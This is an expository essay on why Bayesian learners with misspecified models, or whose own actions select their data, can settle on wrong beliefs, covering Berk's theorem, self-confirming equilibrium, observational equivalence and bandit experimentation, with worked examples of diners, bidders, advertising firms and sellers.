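# Why Learners with a Wrong Model May Never Discover Their Error

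## Learning from data, and learning from data one has produced

A diner has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back. The diner will not find out whether the food is always bad or the cook had a bad evening, because that would require eating there again. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter on biases in learning from experience, starts from this habit of returning to the places one liked and avoiding the others. The habit is usually sensible, but people who overrate a restaurant go back and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it mostly do not.

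Some learners' own choices determine what they observe. A firm learns about demand at the prices it charges, and a central bank learns about the economy at the interest rates it sets. Statisticians worked out decades ago how beliefs change when data arrive regardless of what the learner does. Economists have done most of the research on learners whose actions shape the data. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) trace that research to the 1970s, when Frank Hahn described equilibrium as a state in which new data no longer lead anyone to revise a theory. Under this description, people can be in equilibrium even if their theories are false.

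### The repeated decision

In the standard setting an agent faces the same decision again and again. Each period it chooses an action a, sees an outcome y, revises its beliefs, and chooses again. Behind the outcomes stands the outcome distribution, written Q(y | a): the true probability of each result, given the action taken. The agent does not know Q. What it has is a model class, the set of candidate outcome distributions it considers possible. A parameter θ labels the candidates, and Qθ(y | a) is the probability of outcome y after action a if candidate θ is right. The prior is the weight p(θ) that the agent puts on each candidate before seeing any data, and the posterior is the weight it puts there afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

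p(θ | y, a) = p(θ) × Qθ(y | a) / P(y | a)

Here P(y | a) is the average probability of the outcome across the candidates, weighted by the prior. Candidates under which the outcome was more likely than this average gain weight, and the others lose weight. The posterior becomes the next period's prior.

Suppose the diner thinks that a good restaurant serves a bad meal one evening in ten, that a poor one does so half the time, and that this restaurant is 70 percent likely to be good. After a bad first meal, the probability of "good" falls to (0.7 × 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.07/0.22, or about 32 percent. If the diner eats only at places that are more likely good than poor, they never return. Evenings at home provide no evidence about the restaurant, so under Bayes' rule the probability stays at 32 percent. One good restaurant in ten will lose the diner this way on the first evening. If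 a poor restaurant serves a good first meal, the probability of "good" rises to 81 percent, so the diner comes back, and later meals bring the figure down.

The diner has applied Bayes' rule correctly. If the restaurant is in fact good, the model class is *correctly specified*, meaning that one of its two candidates is true, and the only error is in the weights the diner gives them. If instead the kitchen fails one evening in four, neither candidate is true and the class is *misspecified*. The diner could then eat there every night for years and still be choosing between two wrong candidates.

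Misspecification is common. Esponda and Pouzo write that people misspecify models because they have biases they do not recognise, such as overconfidence, and because they deliberately simplify a world too complicated to model in full. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that every model used in social science is false, and that a fairly moderate amount of data would often be enough to reject it.

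When an agent does not influence the data it learns from, more data will correct a wrong belief if the class of models the agent considers contains the truth, but not if the class omits it.

### Berk's theorem

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) treats learning from outside data as the special case in which the agent has only one possible action. The action then drops out of the notation, and the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution Q(y). To compare candidates, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over a candidate:

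KL(θ) = Σ Q(y) × log [ Q(y) / Qθ(y) ], summed over the outcomes y

It is zero when the candidate matches the truth exactly and positive otherwise.

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed, without assuming that the model is right, that as observations accumulate the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. He named this set the asymptotic carrier. If the class contains the truth, the smallest divergence is zero, and a learner who can tell the candidates apart ends up believing the truth. Otherwise, the learner ends up believing whichever candidate fits best.

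The proof rests on the law of large numbers, and Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets it out for two candidates. Call them θ and η. By Bayes' rule, the odds of θ against η after t observations equal the prior odds multiplied by t likelihood ratios Qθ(y)/Qη(y), one for each observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. By the law of large numbers the average term in that sum approaches its expected value under the true distribution, and this expected value is KL(η) − KL(θ). For large t, then,

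odds of θ against η ≈ prior odds × exp( t × [KL(η) − KL(θ)] )

The prior odds are fixed, while the exponential grows without limit or shrinks toward zero unless the two divergences are equal. With finitely many candidates, one can repeat the comparison for each pair. For a continuum of parameters, the averages must converge uniformly across all parameter values. Esponda and Pouzo ensure this by assuming that the parameter set is closed and bounded and that the likelihoods vary continuously with θ. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the result to classes that finitely many parameters cannot describe.

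Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and an agent who allows only four values for the probability of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The true probability, 0.5, is not among them. The table gives each candidate's divergence, and the odds in favour of 0.6 after 100 tosses that split evenly, if the agent starts with equal weights on all four values.

| Candidate | KL divergence from 0.5 | Odds of 0.6 against it after 50 heads and 50 tails |
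|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | about 790 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.144 | about 230,000 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | about 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

Belief settles on 0.6. Its nearest rival, 0.3, has a divergence larger by 0.067, so the odds favoring 0.6 over 0.3 grow by about 7 percent per toss on average. If heads and tails come up equally often, the odds are roughly 4 to 1 after 20 tosses and 28 to 1 after 50. Bad luck can delay this. Each head doubles the odds and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so 0.3 is ahead after 100 tosses if fewer than 45 are heads, which happens about 14 percent of the time with a fair coin. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that 0.3 is ahead is below one in a thousand.

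KL divergence differs from ordinary distance. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.75, the candidates 0.6 and 0.9 would be equally far from it, but their divergences would be 0.050 and 0.092, and the learner's belief would converge to 0.6. Tails are so improbable under 0.9 that each one sharply reduces that candidate's likelihood.

An agent's beliefs may never settle when two wrong models fit equally badly. Suppose the coin is fair again and the agent allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so from equal weights the odds are 3 raised to the power of heads minus tails. Five more heads than tails make the odds 243 to 1. But the excess of heads over tails is a random walk with no drift, which returns to zero infinitely often and reaches every level on both sides. The agent therefore swings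 for ever between near-certainty that the coin favours heads and near-certainty that it favours tails. Berk used an example of this kind to show that belief need not converge. The swings grow with more data. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 in one direction is ordinary, and the odds in its favour are then a 48-digit number to 1.

### Why certainty is no sign of truth

Someone watching the coin would think of 0.5 within a few hundred tosses. The agent never does, because it gave 0.5 a prior weight of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by a likelihood, which leaves it at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes the same point about scientific theories: a surprising observation that follows from a hypothesis should greatly raise one's confidence in the hypothesis, unless that confidence started at zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called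 the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

When the candidates form a continuum, an agent can learn the truth even if its prior probability is zero. An agent who spreads belief evenly over all biases from 0 to 1 gives the single value 0.5 a probability of zero, but still learns that the coin is fair. Every interval around 0.5, however narrow, has some weight at the start, and the weight becomes concentrated near 0.5 as the agent learns. Learning fails when a whole neighbourhood of the truth has no weight, as with the class that holds only 0.25 and 0.75. In infinite-dimensional classes, even a careful statistician can accidentally choose a prior with this flaw. Esponda and Pouzo point to 1986 examples by Diaconis and Freedman in which a prior looks well spread but gives no weight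 to the distributions closest to the truth in KL divergence.

Beliefs usually converge in a misspecified class just as they do in a correct one, so an agent cannot treat its growing confidence as evidence that the class is right. In an example from Liang, confidence rises while fit worsens. An agent believes that signals come in two types, a and b, and that the share of a is either q (state A) or 1 − q (state B), with q above one half, but every signal is a. If q = 2/3 and the prior odds are even, then after thirty signals the agent considers state A about a billion times likelier than state B, because the posterior compares only these two states and B fits the signals far worse. Yet even under state A, the chance of thirty a's in thirty draws was only about one in 190,000, and the agent still expects a third of future signals to be b.

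Gelman and Shalizi conclude that statisticians have to compare a fitted model directly with the data to find out what is wrong with it. Unlike the Bayesian agent of the textbooks, the scientist who built the model is not certain that one of its candidates is the exact truth, and cannot learn from their posterior probabilities what is wrong with all of them. In Gelman and Shalizi's own work on American voting, they began with a model in which income had the same effect on the vote in every state. Graphs of survey answers against the fitted curves showed a bad fit. They then let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut, which they could not have discovered by updating within the first model.

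### When actions select the data

When the agent can choose among actions, each candidate has a separate KL divergence for each action, because a candidate can describe the results of one action well and of another badly. The agent's beliefs depend on the average of these divergences, weighted by how often it takes each action. Esponda and Pouzo prove the corresponding version of Berk's theorem: if the action frequencies converge, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest average. An action that the agent never takes has zero weight, so being wrong about it does not raise a candidate's average.

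When a learner's actions determine its data, a correctly specified model no longer guarantees that it will learn the truth. The truth still has a divergence of zero, but false beliefs may too. Suppose a shop's daily sales are 10 minus twice the price, plus random noise. At a price of 3, it sells 4 units on average. A shopkeeper who believes that sales are 7 minus the price also expects to sell 4 units at that price, so as long as the price stays at 3, no amount of sales data can distinguish the two beliefs. Yet they recommend different prices, since revenue is highest at 2.50 under the true line and 3.50 under the false one. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), a Bayesian learner faces a similar straight-line relation and knows neither its height nor its slope. Each action adds precision to the slope estimate in an amount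 that grows with the square of the gap between that action and the average of past actions, so an action equal to the average adds nothing. As the learner grows surer, its actions vary less, and under mild conditions on how they respond to belief, it almost never learns the slope.

Economists call an agent's beliefs on-path if they concern actions the agent keeps taking, and off-path if they concern other actions. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given beliefs that are correct on-path but possibly wrong off-path. If the agent's class of models is misspecified, even its on-path beliefs can be wrong. The best-fitting model then typically depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on what the agent believes. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given the model that best fits the data its own actions produce.

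Choosing how much to sample based on earlier results distorts belief even when the agent never gives up an action altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a source whose true mean is zero. The learner then draws ten more if the first two averaged above zero, and only one more if they did not. A first average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 1/6 after the ten new draws, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after the single new draw. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the final averages have a mean of −0.14 across many learners, and 59 percent of them are negative. Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of the sample, have estimates that are right on average. But if payoffs and prior are both normally distributed, and a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, more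 than half of these learners still end with an estimate below the prior mean. The bias in the averages fades as samples grow, unlike the diner's error, which persists because the diner collects no more samples.

The obvious remedy is exploration, which means taking an action for what it reveals and not only for its expected payoff. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, describe a price as both a source of profit and an experiment about demand, and the two uses conflict whenever the most informative price is not the most profitable one. For the diner, exploring means going back to a restaurant that is probably poor. One good meal would raise the probability of "good" from 32 to only 46 percent, so the diner would need two in a row to consider the place worth visiting, and at a poor restaurant each of those dinners has an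 even chance of being bad. Kaji and colleagues note that the missing evidence can also come from outside data, experiments that someone else imposes, or natural variation. A friend who eats at the restaurant every week could tell the diner how often the food is bad.

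## Wrong beliefs that fit everything the agent sees

The shopkeeper who always charges 3 cannot tell two demand lines apart, because average sales at that price are 4 on both. A learner's ability to tell environments apart depends on its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose each action based on the actions and outcomes so far. The rule may include random choices. Two environments are *observationally equivalent under a policy* if every record of actions and outcomes that the policy can produce has the same probability in both.

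In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability of a record is a product with one factor for each action and one for each outcome. Writing π for the policy,

P(a₁, y₁, a₂, y₂, …) = π(a₁) × Q(y₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, y₁) × Q(y₂ | a₂) × …

The π factors are the same in every environment because the agent chooses its actions using only its record. The environment affects only the Q factors, and only at the actions the agent takes. If another environment Q′ agrees with Q at all of those actions, replacing Q with Q′ leaves every factor unchanged. The agent can therefore at best use its record to narrow the possibilities to the set of environments that agree with the true one on the actions taken. For the shopkeeper, this set contains every demand curve, straight or bent, that gives the true distribution of sales at a price of 3.

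Economists call this partial identification. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022) use it in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* to explain why policies often persist. They argue that when there are no switching costs, a policy lasts because the policy maker's goals and beliefs last.

More wrong beliefs fit the evidence when the agent sees less than the full outcome. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers players in a game who hold conjectures about what the others do. Given a player's action, a conjecture is consistent with the truth if both imply the same distribution of feedback. Suppose a bidder values an item at 100 and always bids 50 in sealed-bid auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The auctioneer tells the bidder only whether they won, which happens 40 percent of the time.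 Any conjecture under which 50 beats the highest rival bid in 40 percent of auctions is then consistent. Formenti proves that if players observe their own payoffs, all consistent conjectures imply the same expected payoff for the action taken, which here is 0.4 × 50 = 20. They may imply different expected payoffs for a bid of 61. If the auctioneer published all the bids, only the true distribution of rival bids would be consistent.

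### Self-confirming equilibrium

Suppose the highest rival bid is 49 in 40 percent of auctions and 60 in the rest. The bidder is right about the 49 but believes the other bids exceed 100. Given this belief, the best whole-number bid is 50. A bid of 61 would win every auction and raise the average payoff from 20 to 39, but the bidder sees no reason to try it.

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. A self-confirming equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs only about what happens in actual play. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, also requires correct beliefs about what the other players would do in situations that never arise. According to Formenti, Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently introduced the same idea in 1987 as conjectural equilibrium.

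Since nothing the agents observe contradicts their theory, Esponda and Pouzo regard self-confirming equilibrium as one interpretation of the idea of equilibrium in Hahn's *On the notion of equilibrium in economics* (1973). They add that the agents' model need not be misspecified. The bidder may well have considered the true distribution of rival bids but given it too little weight.

People discover some false beliefs by acting on them. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a peasant who can eat the seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. A dictator takes 1 of the 4 under a low tax and all of it under a high tax, and sets the high tax only in wartime. War and peace are equally likely, so planting is worth 1.5 on average and the peasant plants. An econometrician finds that revenue is 4 in high-tax years and 1 in low-tax years,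 and recommends a permanent high tax. The peasant stops planting and revenue falls to zero. The example illustrates the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

A dictator who follows bad advice will eventually see that it was bad. But a dictator who wrongly believes that a good policy is harmful will never adopt it, and so will never get the data that would correct the mistake. Fudenberg and Levine call both kinds of false belief superstitions, and they expect the kind that prevents action to last longer.

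Agents who dislike unknown odds are even less likely to try a different strategy. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent who repeats one strategy learns the distribution of its payoffs, while the payoff distributions of other strategies remain unknown. The more agents dislike this uncertainty, the larger the set of self-confirming equilibria. The paper calls this result a kind of status quo bias. Formenti found that this pattern can break down if agents also fear that none of their models is right.

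### A firm that advertises too little

In an example from Kaji and colleagues, we can calculate every wrong belief that fits everything the agent sees. A firm chooses x, the amount by which it shifts its advertising effort up or down from a neutral level. Its sales are a straight-line function of x plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its payoff is sales minus a cost of x²/2. True mean sales are 10 + 10x. An extra unit of x adds 10 to mean sales and about x to cost, so the firm does best at x = 10, where its mean sales are 110, its cost is 50 and its mean payoff is 60.

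Now suppose the firm believes mean sales are 26 + 2x. It thinks an extra unit adds only 2 to sales, so it chooses x = 2 and expects to sell 26 + 4 = 30. True mean sales at x = 2 are also 10 + 20 = 30, and the firm is right about the noise too. Its payoff is 28. It believes that x = 10 would bring in sales of 46 at a cost of 50, a loss of 4, but that choice would actually more than double its payoff.

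The same reasoning gives the whole family. A firm that believes mean sales are a + bx chooses x = b and expects to sell a + b². On average it sells 10 + 10b. The two amounts are equal if

a = 10 + 10b − b²

So for each slope b, exactly one intercept leaves the firm unsurprised. The firm's average payoff is 10 + 10b − b²/2, or 60 − (b − 10)²/2, so the loss grows with the square of the error in the slope.

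| Believed mean sales | Choice of x | Sales expected and obtained | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0x | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 26 + 2x | 2 | 30 | 28 |
| 35 + 5x | 5 | 60 | 47.5 |
| 26 + 8x | 8 | 90 | 58 |
| 10 + 10x (true) | 10 | 110 | 60 |
| −14 + 12x | 12 | 130 | 58 |

For slopes between 0 and 10, the firm overestimates what it would sell at the neutral level and underestimates what advertising adds, much as an overconfident worker underestimates the return on effort. Two firms with the same intercept of 26 can settle at very different levels of advertising, 2 and 8.

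A wrong belief can last only if it fits the data at the action it leads the firm to choose. At x = 2, every line a + bx with a + 2b = 30 fits, including 20 + 5x. But a firm that believed 20 + 5x would move to x = 5, expect sales of 45 and get 60. Among the lines that fit at x = 2, only 26 + 2x also makes x = 2 the best choice. Kaji and colleagues show that, with probability one, a Bayesian firm either learns the truth or settles on an action where it predicts mean sales correctly but is wrong about the slope, whatever rule it uses to choose x.

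The true relationship need not be a line. Suppose mean sales are 28 + x²/2, or 26 + 2x below x = 6 and 76 + 2x from x = 6 on. The class of straight lines is now misspecified, but both curves give mean sales of 30 at x = 2, so if the noise is the same, a firm that stays there collects data with exactly the same distribution as before. Under the first curve, extra advertising always pays for itself exactly, so the payoff is 28 at every x and the firm's mistake costs it nothing. Under the second, x = 6 would bring in mean sales of 88 and a payoff of 70. The firm cannot learn from its own sales whether it is losing 0, 32 or 42 per period.

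### Why no test can find the error

A better statistician could not find the mistake in the firm's records either. A statistical test is a procedure that takes a record and either rejects a hypothesis or does not. Let φ(r) be the probability that the test rejects after record r. This is 0 or 1 unless the test itself involves chance. In environment Q, the overall probability of rejection is

Σ φ(r) × P_Q(r), summed over all records r

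where P_Q(r) is the probability of the record under the agent's policy. If Q and Q′ are observationally equivalent under that policy, then P_Q(r) = P_Q′(r) for every r, and the two sums are equal term by term. With continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum. Every test therefore rejects equally often in both environments.

Suppose that when the belief 26 + 2x is true, a test wrongly rejects it 5 percent of the time. When the truth is 10 + 10x, the test also rejects that belief 5 percent of the time, so it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The proof applies to a record of any length and to any test, including plots of the errors, Bayes factors and comparisons with a richer class of models. To do better, the firm has to act differently or obtain data from elsewhere.

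### How much evidence a record contains

If two environments differ at an action the agent sometimes takes, the record contains some evidence about which of them is true. To measure it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the record's probabilities in the two environments. The policy factors cancel, which leaves a sum over periods of log [ Q(yₜ | aₜ) / Q′(yₜ | aₜ) ]. If Q is the true environment, each period in which the agent takes action a contributes, on average, the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions at a. Grouping the periods by action gives

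KL(P_Q, P_Q′) = Σ E[Nₐ] × KL( Q(· | a), Q′(· | a) ), summed over the actions a

where Nₐ is the number of times the agent takes action a, and E[Nₐ] is its expected value under Q. The proof in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) takes a few lines and turns on the same cancellation: given the same history, a policy makes the same choice with the same probability in both environments, so the choices themselves add no divergence. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, states the formula for records of random length. It therefore still holds if the agent looks at the results so far to decide when to stop, provided that the expected length and the divergences are finite.

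For normal outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence at an action is half the squared difference between the two means. At x = 10, the firm expects to sell 46 but would sell 110 on average, so the divergence is 64²/2 = 2,048. At x = 2.5, it expects 31 but would sell 35 on average, so the divergence is 8, and a single observation would typically favour the true line by about 3,000 to 1. At x = 2, the divergence is zero. The firm's record contains no evidence against its belief because every action with positive divergence has an expected number of uses of zero.

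Pinsker's inequality limits how well any test can distinguish the two environments. The probabilities of any event in the two environments differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between their laws over records. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) combines this inequality with the same decomposition. Suppose a test should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time and detect a real difference 80 percent of the time. Its probability of rejection must then differ by 0.75 between the environments, so the divergence must be at least 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. If the environments differ at only one action, where the means are 0.5 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each use of that action adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to the divergence. The agent must therefore take that action at least 1.125/0.125 = 9 times on average.

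The minimum number of uses grows with the inverse square of the difference between the means, so means 0.05 apart require at least 900 uses. For means 0.5 apart the minimum is 9 uses, which take 900 periods if the agent takes the action once in a hundred periods. In practice the agent needs more than the minimum, and the usual one-sided test on an average requires 25 observations in this case. Balsubramani derives a sharper bound from the overlap between the two distributions, which raises the minimum from 9 to 14 if the agent fixes the number of uses in advance.

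The formula also applies to a firm whose choices vary before they settle. When the firm chooses x, the true line and the belief 26 + 2x differ by 8(x − 2), so that period adds 32(x − 2)² to the divergence. If the choices approach 2 so quickly that their squared distances from 2 add up to 0.01, the divergence for the entire record is 0.32, however many periods it covers. This is well below the 1.125 that the test requires.

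### Data from other sources

Most real agents probably don't depend on their own records alone. A firm can watch its competitors or read a trade journal, and a supplier's strike may interrupt its advertising for a week. By the divergence formula, such additional data help only if they include outcomes whose probabilities differ between the agent's belief and the truth. More sales figures from x = 2 would not help the advertising firm find its error. A rival that faces the same true line and chooses x = 3 would sell about 40, rather than the 32 the firm expects. One such observation would be close to decisive.

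The firm must also know how the rival's situation relates to its own. If it does not know how much the rival would sell at the neutral level, it can explain the rival's sales of 40 as 34 + 2 × 3, a stronger brand with the same weak response to advertising. To learn the slope, it would have to see the rival change its advertising while other conditions stayed the same. It would also need data from the range where its model is wrong. If mean sales follow 26 + 2x up to a jump at x = 6, rivals at x = 1, 3 and 5 will sell, on average, what the firm predicts. The firm will become more confident in its line, and only a rival at 6 or above could reveal the error.

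Stray data can mislead even when they seem to concern the action in question. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that compete for a multinational's investment. If a country grants the investor a monopoly, each unit invested there yields 1 to the country and 2 to the investor, for a total of 3. Under competition, each unit yields 3 to the country and 1 to the investor, for a total of 4. An international agency has both countries grant monopolies, but one time in ten a single government refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other country. The agency's economists observe a total of zero wherever a government refused and an average of 3.3 wherever it granted a monopoly, so they conclude that monopolies are good policy. If both countries refused together, the investor would stay and each country's total would be 4, but the agency's data contain no such case. Even if each government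 independently refused one time in ten, both would refuse only 1 percent of the time, so the useful evidence would arrive slowly.

Theory can sometimes replace the missing data. Fudenberg and Levine note that an agency that was confident it knew the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would stay.

Self-confirming mistakes cannot affect behaviour if players observe their payoffs and if what they learn about the state of the world does not depend on their own action. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) proves that self-confirming and Nash behaviour then coincide. Suppose a player's belief fits the feedback from the action they take. Since feedback about the state is the same whatever they do, the belief would also fit the feedback from any other action. That feedback includes payoffs, so the belief gives the right payoff for every action, and the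 action that is best under the belief is actually best. The auctioneer who publishes all the bids creates these conditions. A bidder who always bids 50 would then see the rival bids of 60 and raise their own.

### Three kinds of mistake

So far the advertising firm has been right about everything it observes. Suppose true mean sales are still 10 + 10x, but the noise has a standard deviation of 2, while every candidate in the firm's class has a standard deviation of 1. At x = 2, the best-fitting lines are still those that pass through 30, and 26 + 2x is one of them. The firm therefore has no reason to change its choice of x, and its behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It is no longer a self-confirming equilibrium, because the firm is wrong about the spread of its own sales. Each period adds about 0.81 to the divergence between belief and truth, and seven observations are enough for a test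 of the spread with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power.

If the firm runs that test, it will learn that its class is wrong, but it still won't learn that it advertises too little, because the line 26 + 2x fits its data exactly once it has corrected the standard deviation.

The table compares the three cases for a firm that stays at x = 2 and believes that mean sales are 26 + 2x with a standard deviation of 1.

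| Case | Example of the truth | Divergence added per period | What the firm can find in its own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, wrong belief | Mean sales of 10 + 10x | 0 | No evidence against the belief |
| Wrong class, exact on-path fit | Mean sales of 26 + 2x, and 50 more from x = 6 on | 0 | No evidence against the belief or the class |
| Wrong class, visible misfit | Mean sales of 10 + 10x, with a standard deviation of 2 | 0.81 | Evidence that the class is wrong, if the firm tests for it, but none about the slope |

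## Why a rational learner stops experimenting

The advertising firm at x = 2 has no evidence against its belief. It could get some by changing its advertising for a week, but it doesn't, because it expects to lose money that week and gives no weight to what it would learn. A more far-sighted firm would count the information as part of the return. Economists have found since the 1970s that even such a firm can rationally stop experimenting before it knows the true line, although that line is in its model class.

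### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses each period between a safe option, which always pays 0.45, and a risky one, which pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The risky option succeeds with probability 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and the agent initially thinks good and bad are equally likely. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slang term for a slot machine.

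A myopic agent, which cares only about the current period, starts with the risky option because its expected payoff is 0.5. Each success multiplies the odds that the option is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. If the first trial fails, the probability that the option is good drops to 30 percent and its expected payoff to 0.42, so the agent switches to the safe option. The safe payoffs carry no information about the risky option, so the agent's belief stays at 30 percent and it never tries the risky option again.

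Early successes make this less likely but do not rule it out, because the agent quits as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. Let q be the probability that this ever happens to a good option. The first trial fails with probability 0.3, and the agent quits at once. Otherwise failures must make up a deficit of one and then gain one more, which happens with probability q². So

q = 0.3 + 0.7q²

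The solutions are 1 and 3/7. The right one is 3/7, because a good option's successes outnumber its failures in the long run. When the option is good, then, the agent abandons it forever in 43 percent of cases, and from then on earns 0.25 less per period than it could. It always abandons a bad option eventually, after 2.5 trials on average.

The agent's probabilities are still accurate. Each agent that quits believes there is a 30 percent chance that it has left a good option, and exactly 30 percent of the agents that quit have done so.

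Patience makes the agent tolerate more failures. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight on next period's payoff relative to this one. Suppose failures lead by j, and the agent considers staying until they lead by j + 1. In each period of that stretch it earns 0.25 more than the safe payoff on average if the option is good, and 0.15 less if it is bad. Let T be the length of the stretch, and let G and B be the expected values of δ to the power T for a good and a bad option. The expected gain is then 0.25(1 − G)/(1 − δ) if the option is good, and the expected loss is 0.15(1 − B)/(1 − δ) if it is bad. The odds of "good" are (3/7)ʲ, so staying pays if

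(3/7)ʲ > 0.6 × (1 − B)/(1 − G)

G is the smaller solution of G = δ(0.3 + 0.7G²), and B is the smaller solution of B = δ(0.7 + 0.3B²), by the same reasoning as for q. For every discount factor below one, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as j grows, while the right-hand side is a fixed positive number. Every such agent therefore quits at some lead k. A good option reaches that lead with probability (3/7)ᵏ, because the lead of failures over successes must grow by one k times.

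| Discount factor | Lead of failures at which the agent quits | Probability of abandoning a good option | Average number of trials of a bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7.9% | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1.4% | 12.5 |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.1% | 20 |

Keskin and Zeevi (2017) recount in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that the economist Michael Rothschild asked in 1974 whether an agent that follows the best possible plan over an endless discounted future will keep using the best option. He found that with positive probability the agent never identifies that option. He called this *incomplete learning*, meaning that the agent's beliefs settle without reaching the truth, however long it continues.

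Incomplete learning does not always harm the agent. An agent that quits a bad option also remains unsure forever, but it has made the right choice. Philippe Aghion and co-authors drew this distinction in 1991 by calling learning adequate if the agent finds out enough to earn as much as it would if it knew the truth. In the bandit, learning is inadequate only when the agent abandons a good option.

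Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the general problem of an agent that can give up payoff now for information that raises its payoff later. Under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of their cases and not in others, depending on how much payoff the agent must give up to keep learning.

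### Prices that reveal nothing

In the bandit, each further trial of a doubtful option reduces the expected payoff substantially. A seller who can change a price by a penny can experiment almost for free, yet Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that such a seller may also fail to learn. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) retells the example. Each period, a customer hears a price and either buys one unit or leaves. The seller knows that one of two straight lines relates the price to the probability of a purchase, and the lines cross at a price between the best prices for each.

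For instance, let the probability of a purchase at price p be either 1.1 − 0.6p, the steep line, or 0.9 − 0.4p, the flat one. The best price is about 0.92 for the steep line and 1.125 for the flat one. At a price of 1, both lines give a probability of one half, so the seller learns nothing from the customer's decision. A myopic seller that considers the two lines equally likely charges exactly 1. If it considers one line slightly more likely, it charges a price near 1, and each customer's decision then changes the probability it assigns to that line by at most 2 percent of that probability's distance from one half. The probability can therefore approach one half but never cross it.

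Suppose the seller starts 80 percent sure of the steep line. Its belief in that line must converge either to certainty or to one half. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals its present one, so the probability P of ending in certainty satisfies 0.8 = P + 0.5(1 − P), which gives P = 0.6. The seller becomes certain of the steep line only if that line is true, so if it is true, the seller finds out with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. If the flat line is true, the seller never finds out, and its price converges to 1. This mistake costs little, because a price of 1 brings in 0.5 per customer and the best price about 0.506.

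McLennan proved that the trap can survive when the seller gives some weight to the future. Loertscher and McLennan extend this result to any finite number of candidates, again for small positive discount factors, and their version does not need a barrier that beliefs cannot cross. Near the uninformative action, each change in belief is proportional to the belief's distance from the trap. If a belief moves half the distance closer and then half the new distance away, it ends at 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4 of its original distance. Moves of equal proportion in each direction therefore bring it closer over time. If the changes run mostly towards or away from the trap rather than sideways, a belief that starts nearby will probably converge to it.

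A patient enough seller avoids this particular trap. Loertscher and McLennan explain that when the discount factor is large, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally not worthwhile. The optimal price in McLennan's example then has to jump from one side of the crossing to the other as the seller's belief changes. The best price for each line also happens to lie away from the crossing, so once the seller charges the right price, it keeps receiving evidence that the price is right, at no extra cost.

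Loertscher and McLennan add that a price at which all candidates make the same prediction should rarely arise by chance unless each observation has only two possible values. But if the law fixed a price for many years, the seller has already ruled out every candidate that doesn't fit sales at that price. The remaining candidates all make the same prediction there and differ only about prices that nobody has tried.

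### Acting on the current estimate

Many automated controllers ignore the value of information. They estimate an unknown quantity, act as if the estimate were exact, add the result to the data and estimate again. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Keskin and Zeevi asked whether a controller that follows this rule learns the unknown quantity without deliberately experimenting.

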